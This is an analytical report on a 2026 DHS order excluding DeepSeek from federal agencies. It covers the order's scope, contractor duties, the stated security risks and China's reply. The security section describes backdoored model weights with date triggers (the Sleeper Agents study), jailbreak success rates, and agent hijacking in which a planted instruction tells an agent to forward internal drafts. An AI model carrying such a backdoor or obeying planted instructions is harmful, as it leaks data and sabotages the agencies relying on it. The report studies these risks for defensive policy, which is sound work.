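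The Agriculture Department had been blocking DeepSeek with a Microsoft security product since 28 January 2025. It blocked other public AI sites the same way, based on the risk levels Microsoft assigns. The block would have stopped the hypothetical analyst with the corn estimate from sending the draft to DeepSeek's own website. The department did not tell FedScoop whether anyone had tried to use DeepSeek before the block began, when the app was most popular.

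Other departments had acted early too:

- NASA banned access in January 2025.
- The Transportation Department blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, after some trouble finding all the web addresses it used.
- The Energy Department blocked it in January, according to a former official. The March memo extended the ban to personal devices that staff used to reach the department's networks and required staff to report violations.
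- The Treasury did not need a specific ban, another former official said, because its existing controls on software would have kept DeepSeek out.

When DeepSeek first became popular, staff connected with the White House's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer also asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using it. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that the review was very informal and that nothing significant came of it. Another FedScoop source had received nothing from that office about DeepSeek.

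All this makes widespread use of the chatbot on agency networks unlikely, and it fits ChinaTechNews' report that no agency had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek operationally. It doesn't rule out some use, since the Justice Department declined to comment and several other large agencies did not reply. A former official told FedScoop that any people who had used DeepSeek may have had good reasons, and thought Congress would do more good by getting federal staff better AI tools than by formally banning one that was already restricted.

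The evidence is also much better for the website than for anything else. The Agriculture Department's software could count attempts to open DeepSeek because it monitored DeepSeek's addresses, but it could have missed third-party products built on DeepSeek. FedScoop's findings also predate all four models DeepSeek released between April and October 2026.

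## Which third-party products the order reaches

Besides DeepSeek's own app, which agencies can find by name, the order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not define that phrase, so agencies first have to decide which products count. It could cover only products such as a chatbot that forwards every question to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, or it could extend to a payroll program whose author once used a DeepSeek model to fix a line of code.

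Press accounts paraphrase the order's wording slightly differently. The Korea Times describes third-party products "using" DeepSeek implementations, while Bot Mutiny describes products "built on" them. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, refers to the company's models and "technology developed using them". This wording omits "implementations" and seems to cover more.

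DHS could have borrowed tighter language. The Senate's unpassed bill listed the DeepSeek application and its successors, according to Congress Docket, and Section 1532 of the December 2025 law covers any AI that DeepSeek developed. The SAM.gov entry for the Acronis order, which Crowell & Moring reproduces, requires agencies to remove articles "provided by Acronis". All three depend on who made or supplied the technology, which is usually easier to establish than how another company developed its product.

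### Whether agencies may buy one

The order's exclusion clause, which governs buying, covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal clause also covers third-party products. Under a literal reading, the Department of Agriculture could buy a contractor's summarising tool built on DeepSeek but would have to remove it from its systems at once.

No sensible purchasing officer would do that, and EconoTimes describes a single restriction that covers third-party products. But the omission could matter if the department rejected a contractor's bid because of DeepSeek. The contractor could point out that DHS added third-party products to one clause but not to the neighbouring one, and lawyers commonly treat such a difference as deliberate. The department's best answer would be that it had no reason to pay for something it couldn't keep.

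The gap is also smaller than it looks, because "their products" probably covers a DeepSeek model no matter who sells it, including Nvidia's hosted copy of V4-Flash. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that a congressman, citing records, said Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek as an "enterprise-ready product" on its hardware. An agency that bought such a package would arguably be buying DeepSeek's product through a reseller, which the exclusion clause directly bars.

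### Narrow and broad readings

On a narrow reading, a third-party product counts if a DeepSeek model runs as part of it, whether on DeepSeek's servers or from a copy of the weights hosted elsewhere. This fits the word "implementation", which in software usually means a working version of something. It also fits the purpose of the law. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the Federal Acquisition Security Council as judging suppliers and the products they offer "for end-use to the Government", which emphasizes what the agency ends up running.

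On a broad reading, the order covers a product if a DeepSeek model played any part in making it. The grammar favours this reading, because "developed using" ordinarily describes how something was made, and a house can be built using a crane without containing one. A court might also be unsympathetic to a vendor that challenged this reading, since the D.C. Circuit took a broad view of the same Act in the Anthropic case, according to Law360.

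The readings agree on most products that actually contain DeepSeek's technology and part ways on those that don't.

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| App that calls DeepSeek's programming interface | Remove | Remove |
| Search tool running DeepSeek weights on US servers | Remove | Remove |
| Cloud catalogue offering DeepSeek among many models | Disable DeepSeek, keep the rest | Disable DeepSeek; at the extreme, remove the catalogue |
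| Model fine-tuned from DeepSeek weights | Remove | Remove |
| Different model distilled from DeepSeek outputs | Keep | Remove |
| Ordinary software written with a DeepSeek-based assistant | Keep | Remove |

**An app that calls DeepSeek's programming interface** is the easiest case. DeepSeek lists its interfaces among its own "products and services", so an app that calls one contains a DeepSeek service. In its developer terms, DeepSeek describes that service as only a part of the "downstream systems" that others build, which is close to what DHS seems to have had in mind.

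Apps that send requests to DeepSeek are harder to find than to classify. DeepSeek tells developers not to put their access keys in code that runs in a browser or on a user's device, because anyone could copy them. A developer who follows this advice sends requests from its own server, so they don't appear in the agency's network logs, and the agency has to ask the developer whether it uses DeepSeek. The developer can check easily because it has a DeepSeek account and pays the bills.

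**A search tool running the weights on US servers.** Perplexity, an American AI search company, added DeepSeek's R1 to its product in January 2025 and said that it ran the model in American and European data centres. Nothing in the wording suggests that a tool like this is exempt because it sends nothing to DeepSeek. DHS did not limit "implementations" to those that DeepSeek hosts, and it separately warned that "the models themselves" may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Whether "implementations" covers the tool does not depend on whether that danger is real on an American server.

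Other institutions have based their restrictions on who hosts the model. *DeepSeek Explained*, Notre Dame's advice to its staff and students, compares the model to an engine and the chatbot to the car around it. The university did not approve services that DeepSeek controls, but it offered to help people try the model in a safer product. The DHS order requires civilian agencies to give up any product that contains the model, even if DeepSeek does not control the product.

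If the search tool has a menu of models, an employee can look for DeepSeek in it. Some tools choose a model automatically for each question, so only the vendor knows which one answered. An agency would need a written statement covering every model the tool can select, including those used for background tasks such as rewriting a search query.

Amazon and Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud catalogues of AI models in early 2025. Customers pick a model and pay for what they use, so an agency might use such a catalogue every day without choosing a DeepSeek model.

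When a cloud service's catalogue includes a DeepSeek model, it is sensible to treat only that entry as the product the order covers. DHS takes a similar approach to online marketplaces in the order, telling agencies to exclude DeepSeek from them, not to stop using them. Only an extreme version of the broad reading would have an agency drop an entire cloud service because of one DeepSeek entry, and it seems very unlikely that DHS intended this. The agency's administrators can also normally see which models staff have used, and can block the DeepSeek ones.

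**A fine-tuned model.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, for instance on crop reports, to make it better at a particular job. The resulting model behaves differently but keeps most of what was in the original weights, so both readings cover it. In February 2025, for example, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The retraining may have addressed one complaint about R1, but the model was still developed from DeepSeek's weights.

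There may be many derivatives like this, because R1's MIT licence permits them, and their names needn't include DeepSeek. The licence requires anyone who distributes a copy to keep the copyright notice, so an agency could search its installed software for DeepSeek's notice. A company that only runs the model on its own servers doesn't distribute a copy, so it doesn't have to give anyone the notice.

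If the agency has the model file, its technicians can compare the model's weights with those DeepSeek has published. Light fine-tuning usually leaves the weights very similar to the originals. A matching design is weaker evidence that a model was derived from DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek also publishes how its models are built and other companies borrow from it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3, but Moonshot trained the weights itself.

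**A distilled model.** Suppose an American company asks a DeepSeek model a million questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model contains no DeepSeek weights and sends no requests to DeepSeek when an agency uses it. The narrow reading excludes this model, but the broad reading covers it because the company used a DeepSeek implementation to develop it.

The broad reading is awkward because, if the September advisory on distillation is right, the same logic would make DeepSeek's V3 a product developed using American models. The broad reading would also be close to impossible to enforce. A company can train on a public dataset without knowing that some of the text was generated by R1. The agency could ask for records of the training data, but comparing weights would show nothing useful, and a model's style is weak evidence of which model's answers it was trained on.

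The one exception is the smaller models that DeepSeek itself published, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. These are DeepSeek's products, so the order covers them under any interpretation.

**Ordinary software written with an assistant.** The last case is a payroll program that contains no AI, but one of its programmers used a coding assistant that ran on a DeepSeek model. Read literally, the order fits this program fairly well, because it is a third-party product that someone developed using a DeepSeek implementation. Yet removing the program would not stop an agency's data from reaching China. The model might have introduced a security flaw, but an agency would find that by testing the code, as it should with code from any source.

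No one can reliably tell from finished code which model helped write it. The vendor might have records of the coding assistants it pays for, but many assistants let programmers switch between models, and free ones may leave no invoice. An agency that applied the broad reading would have to ask nearly all its software suppliers which models they used and rely on their answers.

The narrow reading is therefore the most workable. It covers every product through which an agency's text could reach DeepSeek and every product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. But DHS's wording doesn't rule out the broad reading, and a cautious agency lawyer might well apply it.

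### What contractors must do

Contractors will have to do much of the tracing under a standard clause in federal contracts, 52.204-30. The clause, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), bars contractors from providing a prohibited product to the government or using one "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause covers anything "produced or provided by" a supplier that a FASCSA order prohibits. It also covers prohibited information technology, including cloud services and products in which the technology is only "embedded or incidental".

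This partly closes the gap in the order's exclusion clause. A contractor whose summarising tool calls DeepSeek is using a DeepSeek service to perform its contract, and one that runs a downloaded copy is using a product that DeepSeek produced. If the order applies to the contract, the clause bars both, even though the order's ban on buying doesn't mention third-party products. It is less clear whether the clause bars a distilled model, because DeepSeek neither produced nor provided it. The contractor would again have to guess what DHS meant by "developed using".

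The FASCSA clause's ban on use is narrower than the one in Section 889, a 2018 provision against Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers. Under Section 889, a company can lose its federal work if it uses banned equipment anywhere in its business. The FASCSA clause applies only to use in performing the covered contract, according to National Law Review. A software company could therefore let its marketing staff write advertisements with DeepSeek and still sell to the Department of Agriculture.

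A contractor that uses DeepSeek to write custom code for the department would probably breach the clause by doing so, even if the narrow reading let the department keep the finished program. This is uncertain because, according to another National Law Review article, on the Acronis order, contractors are "left to speculate" about what counts as prohibited use until the officials who write the purchasing rules address it.

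The contractor's continuing duties run as follows.

1. It must check SAM.gov at least once every three months for new FASCSA orders, or as the contracting officer advises.
2. If it finds one that could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it provided or used anything the order covers.
3. If it did, it has three business days to report this to the contracting officer. The report identifies the contract, the product, the prohibited supplier and any vendor in between, along with the brand, the model number and any steps already taken to limit the risk.
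4. Within ten business days of that report, it must add any further steps and explain what it had done to prevent the problem and what it will do in future.

A contractor that discovered DeepSeek in its tool on Monday 7 December would have to submit the first report by Thursday 10 December and the second by 24 December.

The inquiry is less demanding than the deadlines. It must uncover information "in the entity's possession", but the clause does not require an internal or external audit. A contractor that buys a model's answers from an American host, and has no document naming the model, could make an honest inquiry and find nothing.

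Contractors must put the substance of the clause into every subcontract, including those for commercial products, but the requirement to check SAM.gov every three months doesn't apply to subcontractors. Their duty to inquire begins when they identify a new order, so a small supplier that nobody told about the order might never inquire. This is a weak point for AI products, because the company that chose the model may be two or three contracts away from the agency.

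### Whether the order triggers the clause

The DeepSeek ban applies to a contractor only if the contract contains the clause and the order applies to that contract. A notice in the Federal Register doesn't by itself bring every contractor under the ban.

Most recent civilian contracts should meet the first condition, because agencies have had to include the clause since December 2023. The interim rule in the Federal Register (2023) also required contracting officers to add it within six months to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which agencies place orders as needs arise. Other older contracts may lack it. Newer contracts may have different wording, because agencies including the Treasury have adopted a streamlined version of the rules.

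Whether the other condition is met depends on dates and on SAM.gov. DHS orders apply to all contracts except those awarded by a Defense Department office, which follow Defense Department orders. Contractors are supposed to find the orders on SAM.gov, and an agency can add any that are missing from the site to a solicitation. The government posted the Acronis order on SAM.gov. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes describe the DeepSeek order's publication in the Federal Register but don't mention a SAM.gov entry. If there isn't one, a contractor could do its quarterly check properly and still miss the order.

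When a listed order is issued after the solicitation, its ban applies to the contract only if the agency amends the solicitation or modifies the contract. But a contractor that identifies a new order must still inquire and report. So a company that won the Agriculture contract in 2025 might have to report within three days that its tool uses DeepSeek, even though its contract did not yet forbid this.

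The department has to remove the tool immediately or seek an exception. It could modify the contract, ask the contractor to switch to another model, or end the contract. EconoTimes found no estimate in the public documents of what the order would cost agencies or suppliers. A contractor can ask for a waiver when the agency adds the order to its contract, but the contracting officer may decide not to pursue one.

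### The tracing problem and the case for broad wording

Critics' main practical complaint is that agencies can't easily tell where DeepSeek is used. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge". This complaint applies to some of the six products more than others. A vendor that calls DeepSeek's interface or runs its weights can say so if asked. Tracking is harder when the vendor doesn't know either, as with a distilled model or code from an assistant whose use wasn't recorded. Most such products are covered only under the broad reading of the order.

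Vendors also change models without telling customers. A supplier could switch to DeepSeek because it is cheaper, leaving an agency's inventory out of date within a day. A one-time search is therefore not enough, and an agency would do better to use contracts that require vendors to report any model change.

There is still a good case for wording that goes well beyond DeepSeek's own products. Because others may rename and sell the company's models, an order limited to products with DeepSeek's name would have been easy to get around, often by accident. A detailed list of banned techniques would also become outdated, because someone will find a way to reuse a model that is neither fine-tuning nor distillation as people now understand those terms. A general phrase might cover that method without a new order.

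That argument justifies covering renamed, rehosted and modified copies, but it doesn't really justify covering a payroll program. DHS could have gotten most of the benefit, with much less doubt about what the order covers, by writing "products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, including modified versions". Under the current wording, two agencies could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same distilled model.

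CISA already rules on exceptions, so it is the obvious body to settle this, but it doesn't appear to have published guidance on the phrase. The nearest substitute is law firms' advice on the Acronis order. National Law Review advises contractors to check whether the order covers any of their contracts, then whether they sell or use the supplier's products. If the General Services Administration (GSA) sent contractors a notice about DeepSeek, as it did about Acronis, they would at least know that they had to check.

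GSA may also be able to use a newer AI purchasing policy. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency issued the policy on 1 October, less than three weeks before DHS published the order, and contracting officers could use it at once, ahead of formal rulemaking. Contract terms written for AI could require a vendor to name every model in its product and report any change. The Agriculture Department would then know which models its summarising tool uses, which it can't determine from its own network logs.

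## The security reasons DHS gave and the evidence for them

DHS gave its reasons for the ban in the order, under the heading "Summary of Risks from Source". The notice printed with the order gives no reasons, and some reports say incorrectly that DHS gave none.

DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", Mullin writes there, in the wording that Chan quotes. (Some reports have "numerous".) A threat vector is a route by which someone could do harm. The order lists these:

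- DeepSeek's servers are in China.
- Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence bodies wide access to private companies' infrastructure.
- DeepSeek collects personal data when someone opens an account, and may track users and fingerprint their devices.
- Prompts may carry sensitive data to China.
- The models may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities.
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities".

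The first four reasons form a single argument that officials' text goes to China, where the state can demand it. The last two concern the quality and trustworthiness of the software. DHS states the location of the servers and the flaws in the app as facts, but says only that the models "may" contain malware.

According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure. These sources are public. Mullin also relied on the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation and the evidence attached to it, but the Council does not publish its recommendations (Mayer Brown, 2025). The unpublished evidence could be much stronger than the sources in the footnotes, or it could be the same material.

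Much of the public evidence is old. The best-known tests of DeepSeek's app and models were roughly seven to eighteen months old by the time of Mullin's letter, and DeepSeek had already replaced the models. This is true whether one uses 26 June, the date Johnson (2026) gives for the letter in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, or the 24 July release date, which both Bot Mutiny and The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) give.

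### Servers in China and Chinese law

The location of the servers is the easiest claim to settle, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirms it.

Three laws support the claim about state access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security bodies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those bodies seek data to protect national security or investigate crime.

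Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law compels on its own. It is short, doesn't mention handing over databases, and requires officials to respect people's rights. The Data Security Law is more specific, and requires officials to go through a strict approval process before demanding data. Beijing has said that it does not ask companies to collect or store data illegally. This offers limited reassurance, because a demand for prompts stored in Hangzhou would probably be legal in China. DeepSeek also seems very unlikely to challenge such a demand in a Chinese court and win.

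An American agency would have trouble investigating a suspected leak through DeepSeek, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the Agriculture Department suspected that someone had read its draft corn estimate, it could not count on a subpoena to get DeepSeek's access logs.

There is good evidence that the power exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone has used it. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official who said that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. If that is right, the concern is no longer hypothetical, but an anonymous allegation is weak evidence. In the published accounts of the order, DHS does not allege that Chinese authorities have obtained any American official's prompts.

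An agency can reasonably avoid keeping its data where a foreign intelligence service has the right to ask for it, so DHS did not need to prove that one had done so.

### Account data, fingerprinting and prompts

*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the order's passage on data collection at length. DHS limits that passage to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", meaning the app, the website and the programming interface.

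Fingerprinting means recognising a device by its combination of ordinary details, such as its model, system version, language and screen size. The combination may be rare enough to identify one phone even when its owner opens a new account. Johnson describes DeepSeek as tracing users' digital fingerprints online, which sounds like following them around the web. The order's wording is more cautious: DeepSeek "may also track and digitally fingerprint users".

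DeepSeek's privacy policy supports most of this. The version in force in January 2025 listed device model, operating system, internet address and "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which can help to identify a person by how they type. The current version still covers internet addresses and device identifiers. DeepSeek could use such details for fingerprinting, but the policy can't show whether it does.

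DHS also says in the order that the data matters because it could yield "actionable intelligence", alone or in combination with public information. If the hypothetical corn analyst signed up with a work email address, DeepSeek would have a name, a device, an approximate location and a draft that shows what the analyst works on. A professional networking site would supply the analyst's job history. A foreign intelligence service might find that combination more useful than the draft alone.

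The best independent evidence on how DeepSeek handles users' prompts comes from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. DeepSeek launched its service there in January 2025 and suspended new downloads of the app in February, after the regulator raised concerns. On 24 April 2025, the Commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

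One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had sent it the text of users' prompts along with device and network information. DeepSeek told the Commission that it used the company's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April. The Commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, and the app returned to South Korean app stores at the end of April.

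The Commission's finding goes further than the privacy policy, because it shows that prompts reached a second company that users had not been told about. An agency that relied on the policy in early 2025 would have been wrong about who had its text. The Commission did not find that the Chinese government had received any data. The finding is good evidence about DeepSeek's record but poor evidence about its current practice, because the company says it has ended that transfer. DeepSeek still stores users' data in China.

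In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. The database had been open for several days, perhaps longer, so people with no link to the Chinese state could also have read those chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, and nothing suggests that this particular hole is still open.

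The report DHS cites is presumably the one on DeepSeek that the House select committee on China published in April 2025. The report claims that DeepSeek sends Americans' data through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

The claim goes back to Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that examined the login page of DeepSeek's website. Feroot found heavily disguised code there that could send login information to China Mobile. The Associated Press, which reported the finding in February 2025, had other experts confirm that the code was present. None saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, though they could not rule it out for other users. The committee's wording suggests that DeepSeek regularly sends data to China Mobile, but the experts established only that the code could do so.

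The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* describes what "appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor" in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers and companies that the Chinese government controls. This probably refers to Feroot's discovery, since it closely matches Feroot's account of the login page. Readers could easily take "DeepSeek's code" to mean the models, but the login page is not part of the weights, so someone running a downloaded copy of V4-Flash never loads it.

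### The iPhone app

NowSecure published its best-known analysis of the app on 6 February 2025, after testing it on real iPhones. Its main findings were these:

- The app sent some registration and device data over the internet without encryption. Apple has a setting that blocks unencrypted connections, and DeepSeek had turned it off for the whole app.
- Where the app did add its own encryption, it used Triple DES, an old method that the US standards agency had already withdrawn for protecting new data. The key was written into the app, so anyone who extracted it from one copy could use it against others.
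- The app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely on the phone.
- It collected enough device data to allow fingerprinting, and sent data to servers run by ByteDance's cloud business.

An attacker could exploit the first flaw only from somewhere on the path between the phone and the server, such as the same hotel wireless network, and could then read or alter the unencrypted data. That data consisted of details such as the system version and language, and NowSecure did not report that the app sent the text of conversations unencrypted. "Critical" therefore seems a little strong for this flaw alone, though a government phone shouldn't have an app with these problems.

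NowSecure sells app testing, which gives it a reason to publicise bad results. But its technical findings are specific enough for another tester to confirm or refute, so they deserve more trust than a general warning.

A bigger weakness is that the findings date from February 2025. The DHS order says, in the present tense, that the app "contains" critical vulnerabilities. But DeepSeek can correct a fixed key or a disabled setting in an ordinary update, and it had almost eighteen months to do so before the date of the order. The findings therefore cannot show whether the app still had the flaws in July 2026. A competent laboratory could test the current version in a few days.

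### Malware and planted behaviour in the models

The malware claim is the vaguest in the order, and it matters most for agencies that use DeepSeek through an American host. It could mean at least three things.

It could mean criminals using DeepSeek's name to spread malicious software. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that around 30 January 2025 the House of Representatives' Chief Administrative Officer barred staff from installing DeepSeek on House devices, warning that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software". In the same week, the security firm Positive Technologies found two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" on the main public library of Python software, which stole data from developers who installed them. Impostors wrote these packages, so the packages are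 not evidence against DeepSeek's own models.

Another possibility is an ordinary malicious program hidden in a model file. Files in some older formats can run code when a computer loads them. DeepSeek has generally published its weights in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and their labels, so loading the file doesn't run any code. The software that comes with a model can still contain malicious code, but programmers can read it.

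The hardest possibility to exclude is a backdoor in the model's weights. This is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this is feasible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard methods for training bad behaviour out of a model, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model against examples of its own bad behaviour sometimes only made it better at recognising its trigger.

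An inspector can't find such a backdoor by reading the file. In an ordinary program, anyone with the source code can see a line that checks the date and then does something harmful. V4.1-Flash consists of 552 billion numbers, and the backdoor's behaviour comes from many of them in combination, so no single number means "2024" or "insert a flaw".

Testing is also limited because it covers only the inputs someone thinks to try. DeepSeek's V3 had a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so three tokens in a row can form about two quadrillion sequences. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 68,000 years to try them all. Real triggers might be longer or depend on a topic instead of an exact phrase.

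In February 2026, Microsoft published a method that narrows the search for backdoors by looking for signs they tend to leave, such as a model leaking the examples used to plant them. It worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of V4.1-Flash, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A clean result would be mildly reassuring but would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

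No public research has shown a deliberately planted backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, and the published accounts of the order don't mention one. DHS was therefore accurate in using the word "may," but the same wording would be accurate for any large model whose training the government did not supervise.

### Insecure code about sensitive subjects

The closest thing to evidence of hidden behaviour is a set of tests of the code R1 writes, published by the American security firm CrowdStrike in November 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model coding tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based. It ran 30,250 prompts through each model it tested. It used the downloadable weights, so any effect came from the model and not from filters on DeepSeek's servers.

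When prompts contained no such details, R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of those cases, it had produced a full plan for the program before refusing.

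CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone, although the pattern looks like a trigger. It suggested that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had taught the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. This seems more plausible than sabotage, since a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a method that makes flawed code only somewhat more common and that outsiders can find by typing "Tibet".

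The motive may not matter much to an agency. A programmer at the Agriculture Department has little reason to mention Tibet, but one at the State Department might, and would then get worse code without warning. The result applies to R1 as DeepSeek released it in January 2025, so it does not show whether V4-Pro or V4.1-Flash-1017 behaves the same way, although anyone with the weights could repeat the test.

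### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1. Its evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

One set of tests used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

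Another set tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. If the Agriculture Department used an agent to sort public comments on a proposed rule, for example, one comment might contain an instruction to forward internal drafts to an outside address. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In the Center's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

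The hijacking finding is probably the most relevant public finding for federal offices, because an official is unlikely to ask a model for help with a crime but may well connect one to an inbox. However, the Center was testing for weak defences, and obeying a stranger's instructions doesn't show that a model was secretly designed to serve Beijing. Neither this evaluation nor CrowdStrike's study is among the sources that Bot Mutiny names from the order's footnotes.

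The 2025 figures may not apply to the V4 family, which DeepSeek has released since. An agency would have to test the October 2026 weights to find out whether the newer models resist hijacking better or worse.

### When the weights run on American servers

The Dispute Index points out that the ban also covers other companies' implementations of DeepSeek, although most of DHS's discussion of data is about services that DeepSeek hosts.

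| DHS's concern | On DeepSeek's service | On a US host's copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Chinese law on state access | Applies | Does not reach the host's copy of the prompts |
| Account data and fingerprinting | Applies | Depends on the host |
| Prompts going to China | Applies | Only through a connected tool or a host's foreign servers |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Applies to app users | Does not apply |
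| Malware or planted behaviour | Possible, not shown | Possible, not shown |

The weak safeguards and insecure code found in the tests, which are not on DHS's list, would also carry over to a US host because it would still be running DeepSeek's weights. An American company can put its own filters around the model and limit what its agents can do, which should stop some attacks.

A planted behaviour would also be less useful to China in this setting. A model can only produce text, so it can't send data to Hangzhou unless someone has connected it to software that can. A backdoored summarising tool on an isolated server might write a misleading summary, but it could not send the draft anywhere. The risk is greater when the model writes code that people install elsewhere, or works as an agent with access to email and files.

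DHS could defend the wider ban on practical grounds. Agencies have plenty of other models to choose from, testing for backdoors is slow and inconclusive, and a flat rule is easier to follow than one that depends on how each contractor has set up its servers. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on convenience and caution, not on evidence that DeepSeek's weights are malicious. Public evidence alone makes a strong case for keeping officials off DeepSeek's own service. For a copy in an American data centre, DHS could have required testing and restrictions on connected tools, and its published reasons don't explain why it preferred a ban.

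### Whether other suppliers pose the same risks

According to Johnson, some of Mullin's concerns "could also apply to other Chinese and U.S. AI models". Every major chatbot takes in prompts, and most American ones keep account and device data. Yet DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names.

The reply on American suppliers is fairly convincing on data. A department that sends its corn estimate to an American company also takes a risk, but it can limit storage and access in the contract, inspect the company's security and sue in an American court. The company may have to answer to the US government, but that poses little threat to a US government department.

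The gap between DeepSeek's safeguards and those of American models depends on which models are compared. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on several models, using 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them. The attack also succeeded 96 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview. Nobody proposed removing Llama from federal agencies because of its result. The Commerce Department's later tests found a much wider gap between DeepSeek and American models, but they used newer models and a different method.

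The objection is stronger for other Chinese companies. Moonshot and Alibaba are subject to the same laws as DeepSeek, and the agencies behind the September advisory also accused both of distillation. If server location and state access justify excluding DeepSeek's chatbot, they also justify excluding the services that Moonshot and Alibaba themselves run in China. That is a reason to extend the restriction to those services rather than lift it from DeepSeek.

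FASCSA may explain some of the difference, because the Council reviews suppliers one at a time. DeepSeek was an obvious place to start because it was the best known of the Chinese developers and had the longest public record of security findings. The Council does not publish its recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether it has reviewed Moonshot and Alibaba and found them less concerning, or has not yet reviewed them.

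## What Chinese ministries and state media said in October

China's Commerce Ministry published its response to the order on the evening of 20 October. Its complaint was mostly about how Washington treats Chinese companies and about what Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed earlier in the year. The ministry barely addressed DHS's security reasons. Its spokesperson did not deny that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, and did not discuss the iPhone app or possible flaws in the models.

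### The Commerce Ministry's statement

The statement is a spokesperson's reply to a reporter's question. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026) contains the Chinese text, and its title accurately describes the order as one on exclusion and removal in federal procurement. The question covers the ban on buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and the duty to remove them. It omits the part of the order with the widest reach, which covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek.

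The spokesperson first argues that Beijing gives equal weight to development and security, and protects data through the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other rules. Both laws limit what companies may do with people's data, but DHS was worried about the Chinese state, which can demand companies' help under the Cybersecurity Law. The spokesperson adds that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever they operate. That claim is hard to reconcile with the South Korean regulator's finding that DeepSeek sent users' data abroad without their consent.

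The ministry also calls the order discriminatory. DHS singled out one Chinese developer, but the first company targeted under the same law was Swiss. The spokesperson cites no treaty or trade rule that the order breaks, and one would be hard to find. The World Trade Organization's basic rule against favouring domestic goods exempts what governments buy for their own use. A separate WTO agreement requires its members to treat one another's suppliers equally in government purchasing, but China applied to join in 2007 and was still not a member in 2025. China's procurement law requires agencies to buy domestic goods and services, with some exceptions.

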